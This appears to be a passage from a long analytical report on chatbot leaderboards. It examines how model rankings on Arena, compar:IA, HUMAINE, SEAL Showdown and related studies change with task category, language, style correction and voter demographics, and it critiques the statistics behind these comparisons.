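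The agreement largely disappears among the ten models at the top of the overall board. These models form 45 pairs, of which the software and creative writing boards rank 21 in the same order and 23 in opposite orders. The remaining pair can't be compared because both models fall outside the software top fifteen. The rank correlation is close to zero.

That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. The top ten models are only about 25 points apart overall, so errors in the category scores can easily change their order. Choosing models by their overall score also makes the two categories look more opposed than they are, because a model that is weaker at one kind of task needs to be stronger at another to reach the top ten.

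The result depends on which models are compared. For the nine models in the top fifteen of both categories, the rank correlation is about 0.4. With only nine models, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The published ranks therefore can't show whether the leading models' true order is moderately similar across the two categories or unrelated.

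The pooled ranking of the top ten models is closer to their software ranking (rank correlation of about 0.77) than to their creative writing ranking (about 0.37), as one would expect when software has twice as many votes. The overall order is a weak guide for a novelist choosing among these ten models.

### Style control: separating the writing from the answer

Categories divide votes by what the visitor asked. Style control, which Arena's researchers introduced in August 2024, adjusts for how the models presented their answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang observed in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. They suspected that long answers with plenty of formatting were winning votes because of their presentation.

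Their method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length, the term uses the relative difference between the two answers:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) matter little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where z is about 0.02 in size. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens z is 0.33. The formula for a vote then becomes

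P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

where γ measures how strongly length affects votes. The search that finds the models' scores finds γ at the same time. The method treats headings, bold text and lists in the same way, each with its own coefficient.

Suppose γ is worth 100 points on Arena's scale and A's answer is three times as long as B's. Then z is 0.5, and length alone gives A a 50-point advantage. If A and B were otherwise equal, A would win 57% of such votes. The ordinary formula would rate A 50 points higher than B, while the version with style control would give both models the same score.

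The search can separate length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answers are longer than usual, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially in the ranking. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length had a far larger effect than any of the formatting features.

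The same votes had produced two different rankings, depending on whether length and formatting counted as part of a model's quality. Anyone who publishes a single score has to choose whether to count them. One reason to remove their effect is that a developer can make answers longer without making them more correct. But length and formatting also affect how useful an answer is to someone who wants a quick or clearly laid out one.

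Style control also can't fully separate style from quality. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may be more accurate and also write more, in which case the correction would lower its score for something that helped the user. The researchers proposed randomised trials to settle the question.

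In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and later extended the correction to an answer's sentiment and number of emojis. The same difficulty remains because, as Arena acknowledges, cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Both corrections estimate the average effect of a style across everyone whose votes are in the fit. In the earlier example, where some users prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, a single coefficient for length would again describe the balance between the two groups. Correcting for length would remove some of the average advantage of long answers, but neither group could learn from the result which model suits them.

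### Where categories run out

Categories are coarse. A model that explains error messages well may be poor at designing a database, yet both tasks fall under Software & IT Services. Arena also chooses the categories, so a teacher who wants reading exercises for eight-year-olds has to guess whether the creative writing board is a better guide than the overall one. Categories also can't separate people who want different answers to the same prompt, and Moondra and colleagues found that grouping votes by task explained little of the disagreement among voters.

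Narrower categories would fit each user better but would have fewer votes, making their rankings less certain. In February 2026, Arena (2026) published a leaderboard for HTML, the language of web pages, with 123,082 votes on 46 models. The top model had only 419 votes and a score of 1,557 ± 33, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth. The tenth-placed model, with 348 votes, could have been anywhere from fifth to nineteenth.

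New models have this problem even in coding, one of the larger categories. Argon's first place in October was based on 1,233 coding votes. Under Arena's rule for overlapping intervals, its rank spread would have been from first to at least eleventh. GPT-6.1 Sol was eighth with 911 votes. Arena requires 1,000 votes before it lists a model, so the minimum evidently doesn't apply within each category.

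Places can therefore change quickly. IT之家 (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had climbed seven places in one week to fifth on the coding board, with 1,444 votes. Only five points separated second place from seventh. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, entered the coding top ten in late August while ranking 30th overall, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-October, with 7,267 coding votes, it was 27th in coding. New rivals had arrived by then, but its early place may also have been partly luck.

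A category with 1% of Arena's votes would have about 92,000 votes. Each vote compares two models, so an even spread over 427 models would give each model about 430 votes and a margin of error of more than 30 points either way. That is nearly as large as the gap between first and fifteenth place on the overall board. A new model like Carbon, with 4,255 votes in total, would have only about 43 in the category and a margin of roughly 100 points. Prompt-to-Leaderboard tries to avoid this limit by training a language model on all the votes to predict a ranking for a single prompt.

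## How much do rankings change with the language?

People write to Arena in more than a hundred languages, and a model that writes good English may write clumsy Thai. Moondra and colleagues, who have studied this most closely, conclude that language is the main source of disagreement among Arena's votes. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of their language groups are too small to rank the models. Other evidence, mostly from France, suggests that the broad order of models is similar across languages, but it does not show which leading model is best in any language other than English.

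### A ranking for each language

Moondra and colleagues used a public release of Arena votes on 52 models, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties. The prompts were in 116 languages, which they sorted into families such as Germanic and Slavic. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each language, each family, each of ten kinds of task and each combination of these that had at least 50 votes. This gave 389 rankings, including the pooled ranking.

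The top five models overall were xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's o3 and three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each shifted by 5 to 14 places on average across the language families. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last of the 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

Each language's ranking also fitted that language's votes much better than the pooled ranking did, giving higher chances of winning to the models that actually won. The researchers describe the gap between the best and worst scores in the language rankings as two orders of magnitude wider than in the pooled ranking. Rankings by task hardly improved on the pooled ranking. The paper concludes that the apparent noise in Arena's votes comes from mixing groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

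### Fifty votes can't rank 52 models

Ranking 52 models on one scale requires at least 51 votes, because the comparisons must link all the models. Fifty votes are too few even if each compares a different pair. The paper acknowledges a case of missing links among Italian creative writing prompts. Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon model, but no vote compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still put all four in order.

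A group of 50 votes also gives each model only about two votes. Even if all the models were equally good, a model with two votes would have a one in four chance of winning both and a one in four chance of losing both. When a model has won every vote, a higher score always fits the Bradley–Terry formula slightly better, so there is no finite best score and the computer stops at some very high number.

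This may be why the scores spread so widely. The paper's pooled scores span 277 points from first to last. On Arena's scale, a spread a hundred times as wide would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 that the first-ranked model beats the last, which no collection of votes could establish.

The better fit has the same weakness, because the researchers tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it. Fitting 51 free scores to n votes lowers the average penalty by roughly 51/(2n) compared with the true scores, just by matching chance results. With 500 votes, that is about 0.05. If the better model typically wins 64% of the time, knowing the true odds lowers the penalty by only 0.04, from 0.693 for a coin toss to 0.653. In a language with 500 votes, fitting noise could therefore lower the measured penalty more than knowing the true odds would. On new votes, the same ranking would have an average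 penalty about 0.05 higher than the true scores.

Coverage, the paper's other main measure, rewards overconfidence. It is the share of votes in which the ranking had given the winner at least a certain chance of winning, such as 70%. At that threshold, the pooled ranking's coverage was only about 10%. A ranking that listed the models in random order, a thousand points apart, would have coverage of about 50%, because it would predict a near-certain winner in every vote and be right half the time.

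Moondra and colleagues compared their language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores spread much less. That would be good evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but neither the text nor the captions give their sizes. A random group of 10,000 votes would have a narrow spread whether or not language matters.

Group size could also explain why task seemed to matter so little. Every vote belongs to at least one of the ten tasks, so the task groups average more than 10,000 votes. The 116 languages average fewer than 1,000, and most have far fewer than that because a few languages have most of the votes. Even if neither task nor language had any effect, the rankings from small groups would differ sharply from the pooled ranking, while those from large groups would resemble it.

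The rankings with the most confident predictions fit this explanation. The researchers used two methods to search for a small set of rankings that would give winners at least a 95% chance of winning. At that level, the methods selected groups such as Latin, Malay and Hungarian prompts about creativity, but no English rankings.

### Votes that cancel out

The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. A population with identical tastes would produce the same figure if the models were fairly close, so the figure alone does not show deep disagreement.

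Suppose every voter has a 64% chance of choosing the better of two models, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Out of 100 votes, the 36 for the weaker model would cancel 36 of the 64 for the better one, so 72 votes would cancel. If the 52 models were spread evenly over the 277 points of the pooled ranking, the average gap between two of them would be 92 points, and about 74% of votes would cancel. The paper presents this cancellation as a failure of the pooled ranking, but the ranking itself predicts roughly that much.

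The models' similar ratings also explain much of the low coverage. A model needs a lead of 147 points to have a 70% chance of winning, and few pairs are that far apart. According to the paper, Arena also matches models of similar rank more often.

Another of the paper's figures is wrong. In May 2026, 50 points separated first from fiftieth place on Arena's website. The paper says this gap gives the leader a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's scale the chance is 57%. The paper's conversion table uses the number e where the scale uses 10, so it also gives a 400-point lead a 73% chance, although the main text correctly describes such a lead as odds of about 10 to 1.

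The abstract makes the stronger claim that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable. Whether two models can be distinguished depends on the number of votes as well as the gap between their scores, and 380 direct comparisons are usually enough to detect a lead of 50 points. In the paper's own pooled ranking, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart.

### What holds for larger languages

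Overfitting shrinks as a language gains votes. With 5,000 votes, fitting noise adds only about 0.005, so overfitting would be unlikely to explain a clear improvement in a language of that size. The paper does not report the improvement separately for languages with many votes, but it does show the ranks of leading models in the 15 languages with the most votes. Some models rank near the top in one language and far down in another.

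Shifts of 5 to 14 places are about what one would expect from small samples, even if every language had the same true order. French, for example, accounted for about 1.1% of Arena's votes in December 2025. At that share, the paper's data would include about 1,200 French votes, or 46 for each model, and each score would have a margin of error of about 100 points either way. Neighboring models in the ranking of 52 are on average only about 5 points apart, so a typical chance error would move a model by seven or eight places. Models picked because they lead the pooled ranking also have more room to fall than to rise.

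One of the paper's charts suggests that rankings in different languages have a good deal in common. For each language with at least 100 votes, it shows how often the pooled ranking gave the winner at least a 55% chance. On average, this share is about the same for languages with few votes as for those with many. Languages with few votes have almost no influence on the pooled ranking, so predicting their votes is close to a test on new votes. If their rankings were very different from those in larger languages, the predictions should be less accurate. Individual languages may still differ, and the chart does show some variation between them.

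Models probably rank somewhat differently in different languages, but the paper doesn't establish by how much, or that language matters more than the kind of task.

### Arena's language boards

Arena publishes separate boards for several languages. Each has far more votes in its language than the release that Moondra and colleagues used, which had about 109,000 votes across all 116 languages. The table compares the Spanish, French and German boards with Arena's overall board from December 2025. The Spanish and French boards are from the same month, and the German board is from March 2026.

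| Board | Votes | Models | Developer of the leading model | Leader's score | Votes on the leader | Leader's rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 4,722,035 | 280 | Google | 1,491 ± 7 | 13,801 | 1–2 |
| Spanish | 59,858 | 181 | xAI | 1,504 ± 33 | 402 | 1–12 |
| French | 52,096 | 178 | Baidu | 1,503 ± 47 | 179 | 1–38 |
| German | 116,710 | 245 | OpenAI | 1,518 ± 47 | 171 | 1–30 |

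Each board has a different company in first place, but the language boards don't show which model is best. The German leader could rank anywhere from first to thirtieth. All three leaders have fewer votes than their board's average per model, which is about 660 for Spanish, 590 for French and 950 for German, so luck may have helped them to the top.

Two months earlier, in mid-October 2025, a different model, o3, led Arena's French board with a score of 1,495 ± 27 from 635 votes. At about the same time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall, with 54,137 votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*.

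The top Spanish models came mainly from Anthropic, Google and xAI, much as on the overall board. The French board differed more. A model from the French company Mistral was fifth with 1,479 ± 25, while no Mistral model was in the top nine overall. But its rank spread ran from 1 to 40, and this French board did not correct for style. Both caveats matter when comparing this result with a much larger collection of French votes, on which Mistral has also done well.

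### The French government's arena

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate run an arena called compar:IA. It opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena, but after visitors vote, they also see an estimate of the electricity each model used. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

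The platform's first public ranking, in November 2025, put Mistral Medium 3.1 at the top, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. A government website had ranked a French company's product first, and the result drew criticism. aivancity, a French school of AI, questioned whether users' votes can measure a model's quality and called the ranking more participatory than rigorous. The platform states that the ranking is not an official recommendation and does not measure technical performance or factual accuracy.

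Mistral's models stayed near the top, holding second and third place among 112 models on 16 June 2026, according to compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026). The second-placed model, released in August 2025, had 1,146 points from 5,604 votes. It was 70 points ahead of an Anthropic model from September 2025, evidently Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 4,677 votes. With that many votes, chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Arena ranked the two in the opposite order in November 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 81st place and Mistral Medium 3.1 in 164th.

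Much of Mistral's success seems to depend on how its answers look. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French votes from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works, and found that answers with more bold text, headings and lists won more often. On the live board in July 2026, switching on the correction for length and formatting moved Mistral Medium from 2nd place to 28th and GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

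Li and colleagues found that length and formatting won votes on Arena too, so French voters can hardly be unusual in favouring them. National loyalty is also unlikely to explain Mistral Medium's success in France, because voters don't know which model wrote each answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked three places above Mistral Medium on Arena, also did well in France, where it was fifth before the correction.

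Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and corrected French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. Correcting for formatting brought the ranking no closer to any of them, and the differences were small enough to be chance, so the corrected ranking isn't necessarily better.

Before any correction for style, compar:IA's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Arena's overall ranking across the 49 models that the researchers could match. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, that means about four in five pairs of models are in the same order on both sites. The correlation with Arena's French ranking was no higher, at 0.78 across 40 models.

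If the French language had a strong effect of its own, compar:IA's ranking should resemble Arena's French ranking more than Arena's overall ranking. There is no sign of this, but the test is imperfect because the sets of models differ and Arena's French scores are less precise, which lowers the correlation.

The remaining disagreement has several possible causes besides language. Science and education make up 32% of compar:IA's prompt topics, and schools use the site in class. More than 1.5 million students were expected to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national programme for digital skills. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that the site's publicity encourages questions about French culture. For a time, compar:IA ran open models without the background instructions that commercial models usually have, which may have disadvantaged them.

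### Indian languages

In November 2025, AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, opened an arena for Indian users. In *Indic LLM-Arena*, Khan (2025) explains that many Indians mix languages, such as Hindi and English, within a sentence, and that tests built on a single language miss this. Visitors can type in any mixture of languages, spell Indian words in Latin letters or speak their prompts. Voting and ranking otherwise work as they do on Arena.

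Khan also wants the arena to test knowledge of local customs. He gives the example of a user asking for a housewarming gift. In India, a bottle of wine would often be a poor suggestion and sweets a good one. AI4Bharat launched the arena without a public ranking because it wanted to collect enough votes first. That was sensible, since a ranking can otherwise rest on very few votes. Arena's German leader, for example, has 171. People may question the project's neutrality because Google, which makes chatbots itself, provides cloud credits for its computing power. NE Herald reports that AI4Bharat will run the platform independently.

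An earlier Indian project, *PARIKSHA* (2024), had already published rankings by language. In its Hindi ranking, people scored each model's answers on language quality, how well they did the task and whether they avoided made-up facts. GPT-4o came first with 4.95 points out of 5. Two models called AryaBhatta, based on Google's Gemma, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o for their Hindi (2.00 against 1.95) but came sixth and seventh. They scored lower on the task (1.60 against 2.00) and on avoiding made-up facts (0.60 against 1.00), which a single vote between two answers would not have shown.

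*PARIKSHA* reports 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages, a large project for its time. The models are now old, but its method of scoring separate qualities would still help explain differences between leaderboards for different languages.

### Skill or taste?

Moondra and colleagues describe the differences between languages as differences of opinion, but a model may rank lower in Thai because its Thai is poor, which Thai speakers and a bilingual judge would agree on. Developers train models on much more text in some languages than in others. Termignon and colleagues note that French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Llama 2, an older Meta model. Speakers of different languages may also have different tastes, for example in how formal an answer should be, or ask about different things.

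Suppose model X leads Y in English and trails it in French. Researchers could ask people fluent in both languages to make the same requests in each and vote on the answers. If these voters also preferred X in English and Y in French, the models' skill in each language would be the likely cause, since the people and their requests were the same. Norms of politeness might still differ between the languages, so questions with checkable answers would be a useful second test.

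Researchers could look for differences in taste by showing French and English speakers the same pairs of answers, which translators had put into both languages with equal care. The models' command of French would then no longer affect the votes, so a difference in the votes would suggest that the voters' tastes differ.

The existing vote collections aren't enough for these tests. Arena's public data doesn't identify voters, so researchers can't pick out people who voted in two languages. To protect privacy, compar:IA doesn't require accounts and collects no information about age, education or profession. It has been expanding to other European languages since late 2025, starting with Denmark. Comparing its French and Danish votes would remove differences between platforms, but the voters would still be different people.

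## How much do rankings depend on who is voting?

Arena's voters are self-selected and anonymous, so the best evidence comes from studies that recruited people and asked about their backgrounds. In the largest such study, rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics, though one model still led overall by a clear margin.

With only one vote from each anonymous voter, a split result could mean that voters firmly disagree or that they are all undecided. For each Arena vote, Moondra and colleagues estimate how likely each of their 389 rankings is to represent the voter's true preference, but a single vote from an unknown person could also be a whim.

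Checking whether voters agree with one another doesn't reliably identify careless votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), four committed computer science students rated answers to open-ended questions, and their agreement was low. The paper concludes that on such questions it is hard to tell careless votes from honest differences of opinion.

### PRISM, where this work began

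Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) believe *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* is the first to link people's ratings of chatbots to a detailed survey of the same people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants. After the survey, they asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

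The rankings changed with the voters' region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These were among the largest shifts, and small sample sizes probably exaggerate them. The UK and US samples had about 300 people each, and the rest of the world had about 900 in total. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, chance alone made the top ten models hard to tell apart.

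People from different groups also raised different topics. The researchers tested many links between identity and topic, and about 11% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. A regional ranking may therefore partly reflect what people there asked. But participants still disagreed when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random panels, found each panel's favourite model and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. Models chosen by panels of 100 American men suited the US public less well than models chosen by panels of 100 representative Americans. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose well for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white people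 worse off.

No model was likely to be the first choice of a majority. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared beside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% if all four were equally good. This doesn't prove that people's tastes differ, because a model about 156 points ahead of three equal rivals would also win 45% of the time if everyone had the same tastes but chose with some randomness.

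When the researchers applied their method to Arena's votes, GPT models did much better there than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did worse. Different voters may be one reason for the gap, but PRISM also had more controversial prompts, limited answers to about 50 words and paid its participants.

### HUMAINE: 28 models and 22 groups of voters

Prolific later ran a much larger study of its own, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Prolific recruited them from 22 demographic groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK.

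Participants chose their own topic, and each message went to two anonymous models at once. They had to complete at least three turns of conversation before voting, and the median was six. They then answered five questions, each time picking a model or a tie:

- Which model was better at the task and at reasoning?
- Which had the better communication style?
- Which made the conversation flow more smoothly and adapted better?
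- Which was better on trust, ethics and safety?
- Which was the overall winner?

The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots in 30 ways. Many of those ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers merged them into four.

### How the method separates age from ethnicity and politics

A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three groups, any of which might help explain her vote. Petrova and colleagues therefore fit one extended Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Each chatbot i has a common score θᵢ, plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

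score of i for this voter = θᵢ + (uᵢ,age + uᵢ,ethnicity + uᵢ,politics) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as a single one. If η is the first chatbot's score minus the second's, the chances of a win and a tie are

P(first wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

The number ν measures how readily people call a tie, and each of the five questions has its own value. For two equal chatbots, η is 0, so the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties, and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%.

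The fit also estimates how large the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics typically are. If the age groups mostly agree, for example, it pulls all the age adjustments towards zero. This technique, called partial pooling, keeps a lucky run of votes in one group from moving a chatbot far up that group's ranking.

The last step weights each group's adjustments by its share of the census population. Prolific had sampled the groups in similar numbers, so without this step small ethnic groups would have counted for too much. The weighting averages scores instead of win rates, so it avoids the flattening that occurs when Arena pools votes from different groups, although opposite tastes within a group still cancel out.

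The formula assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared ties. Particular combinations of two characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair. Chance probably inflates the higher figures, because some combinations were rare. For example, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

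### Age changed the ranking most

On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In an earlier post about the project, *HUMAINE*, Prolific's team noted that some models were much more consistent across groups than others.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was one of the less consistent models. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among that older group in both countries.

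Gemini 2.5 Pro also led the overall ranking. Given the votes and the method's assumptions, the probability that it had the highest census-weighted score was 95.6%. That probability can be high even if many people prefer another model, because the score is an average.

### How much of the shift could be chance?

Petrova and colleagues don't estimate how much ranks would differ between groups by chance if every group had the same tastes. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of five to seven for each of the 378 pairs of models. If the models were ranked separately for each group, each score would have a margin of error of 50 to 60 points. If the 28 models were spread evenly over 300 points, errors of that size would move a model by about two places on average. Partial pooling should reduce these shifts, but it's unclear by how much.

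Comparing the three characteristics gives a better check. Their groups were similar in size, so chance should have moved ranks by similar amounts for each. Ranks shifted by 1.3 places for ethnicity and 2.8 for age. Even if the whole shift for ethnicity was chance, removing the same amount of chance from the age figure would leave about 2.5 places (√(2.8² − 1.3²), because independent sources of variation add as squares). The true figure may be lower, because partial pooling removes less noise where the differences between groups look larger. Still, chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect of age.

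The reason age matters is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, and the formula has no term for topic. Older participants in HUMAINE may have preferred Gemini's style or asked about subjects it handled well. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did.

The study also can't measure how consistent each person is, because participants apparently averaged about one comparison each (119,890 judgements in total, at five per comparison).

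Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that leaderboards need carefully recruited voters. PRISM isn't a fully independent check, since it used Prolific's participants and Gordon advised its researchers. But Prolific has published the HUMAINE data, and other researchers have used them.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. Its analysis by group keeps only 15 of these models, to have enough comparisons to connect them. Even then, the largest ethnic group had 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, a typical model's margin of error would be about 16 points in the largest group and 50 in the smallest. The rankings are therefore least certain for the smallest groups, whose preferences are also the most likely to be hidden in a pooled ranking.

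### When voters can't tell the models apart

Participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or a chat about sport or cooking may rarely give anyone a reason to judge a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues suggest using conversations on sensitive or high-stakes subjects to test this properly.

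Models ranked differently on the separate questions, which a single vote would hide. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and conversational flow. Magistral Medium came second on flow, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. The paper is inconsistent about which model led on communication style, naming Gemini 2.5 Pro in one place and a DeepSeek model in another.

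Older people declared more ties. On the overall question, the share of ties was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. With thousands of comparisons in each age group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On task performance, the shares were 32% and 39%. Older people may have found the models more alike, or they may have been more willing to admit they couldn't choose.

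### SEAL Showdown: choosing a ranking by age or country

Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown, a rival to Arena, in September 2025. Its voters are contributors to Scale's platform, who can use leading models for free in a chat application. The application occasionally offers them a blind comparison between the model they are using and another, which they can decline before seeing the answers. Voting is unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

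Because Scale verifies who its contributors are, visitors can select a ranking by country, education, age or language, and Scale later added profession. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) calls the rankings representative and criticises other leaderboards for relying on hobbyists. But Showdown's voters aren't typical of the public either. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives their median age as 31, with 58.2% aged 18 to 34 and 7.4% aged 55 or over. Judging by their CVs, 88.6% had been to university or were still there.

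An age mix like this could reverse a ranking. Suppose model X trails Y by 30 points among people under 35, but leads by 30 among those aged 35 to 54 and by 60 among those 55 and over. If the three age groups were equally large, X would lead by 20 points on average. With Showdown's mix of ages, Y would lead by about 3.

Gu reports how the leading models changed between groups when Showdown opened:

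| Voters | First place |
|---|---|
| Europe | ChatGPT |
| Africa and Oceania | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied |
| Other continents | ChatGPT and Claude tied |
| Aged 18 to 30 | ChatGPT and Claude tied |
| Aged 30 to 50 | ChatGPT |
| Over 50 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied |

Many of these ties could come from small samples. Showdown treats two models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, and smaller groups have wider intervals. On the launch board for all voters, GPT-5 Chat led the best Gemini model by 53 points. Even if every group had the same tastes, the two models' intervals would overlap in any group with less than about 9% of the votes. Africa had 8.6% of the users and Oceania 2.1%, while every other continent had more than 11%. If votes are distributed like users, Gemini tied for first only on the two continents where small samples alone would be expected to produce a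 tie.

The ties between ChatGPT and Claude are even less informative. Claude Opus 4.1 was only 19 points behind GPT-5 Chat overall, so the two would tie in almost any subgroup. ChatGPT's clear lead in Europe and among people aged 30 to 50 is more informative, since the gap in those groups must have been larger than the overall gap.

Gemini's better result among people over 50 is also harder to attribute to a small sample, because that age group probably makes up more than 9% of users. HUMAINE found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people too. The two studies recruited different people and collected votes in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence of a real age effect.

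Comparing Showdown with Arena as a whole can't isolate the effect of their voters, because people also use the two sites for different things. For example, coding made up only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts. Also, about 60% of Showdown's voters had made three or fewer comparisons, too few to show much about each person's tastes.

### Do experts vote differently?

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 prompts from Showdown comparisons. The study sorted voters into 12 professional categories based on their CVs, then tested whether knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of their vote.

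The extra information added 209 adjustable numbers to the formula. If profession had no effect, the test result would have a 95% chance of falling within roughly 40 of 209. The actual result was 393, or 305 after the researchers controlled for prompt topic, so chance is a poor explanation.

The effect is small on average, however. A rough calculation that subtracts the improvement expected by chance suggests that a voter's profession typically changes a model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, or 1.5 after controlling for topic. This is equivalent to about 10 to 14 points on Arena's scale, which can change the order of closely ranked models but would rarely matter to someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

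Averages can hide larger differences in particular fields. In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models considerably higher than other voters did. This held for both Sonnet and Haiku, with and without extended thinking. The engineers may have noticed mistakes that other voters missed.

But engineers may also have asked for different kinds of code. Technology professionals wrote 30% of the technology prompts in Scale's wider data, but half of the prompts about managing large-scale computing infrastructure. Health professionals asked harder medical questions than other people did, and 61% of their medical prompts were rated highly difficult. Controlling for a broad topic such as coding doesn't remove these differences.

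Chiang and colleagues did find that ordinary Arena votes agreed well with expert ratings, so experts and laypeople probably agree on many everyday prompts.

### Are the assistants too alike to reveal people's tastes?

Votes can reveal a difference in taste only if the answers differ in a way that matters to the voters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One person may want an answer that draws on their faith, and another may want a secular one. If both answers are secular, their votes will not show this difference.

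To find out how common the problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts, each with four possible answers, and chose the one they liked best. Three of the answers were written to express different values. For some prompts, one was traditional, another secular and the third balanced between them. For others, the answers contrasted an emphasis on personal freedom with one on economic and physical security.

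People in every country varied widely in their choices. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer.

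The study probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each of the two value scales, so someone choosing at random could easily appear to have strong values. The models' scores were steadier because they averaged over all the prompts. But this difference in the number of prompts can't explain why the models consistently leaned to the same side.

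Votes on answers from different companies' models may have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and had an AI judge choose between them based on a given set of values. Training a model on these choices barely moved it towards those values. They then repeated the process with four answers that a single model had written to represent diverse values. This time, the retrained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model.

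HUMAINE may therefore have found only small differences between political and ethnic groups partly because the assistants' answers were too similar. Someone choosing among today's assistants can still rely on that result, because a preference that no assistant satisfies won't help them decide. A developer who wants to know what users are missing needs to have them compare more varied answers.

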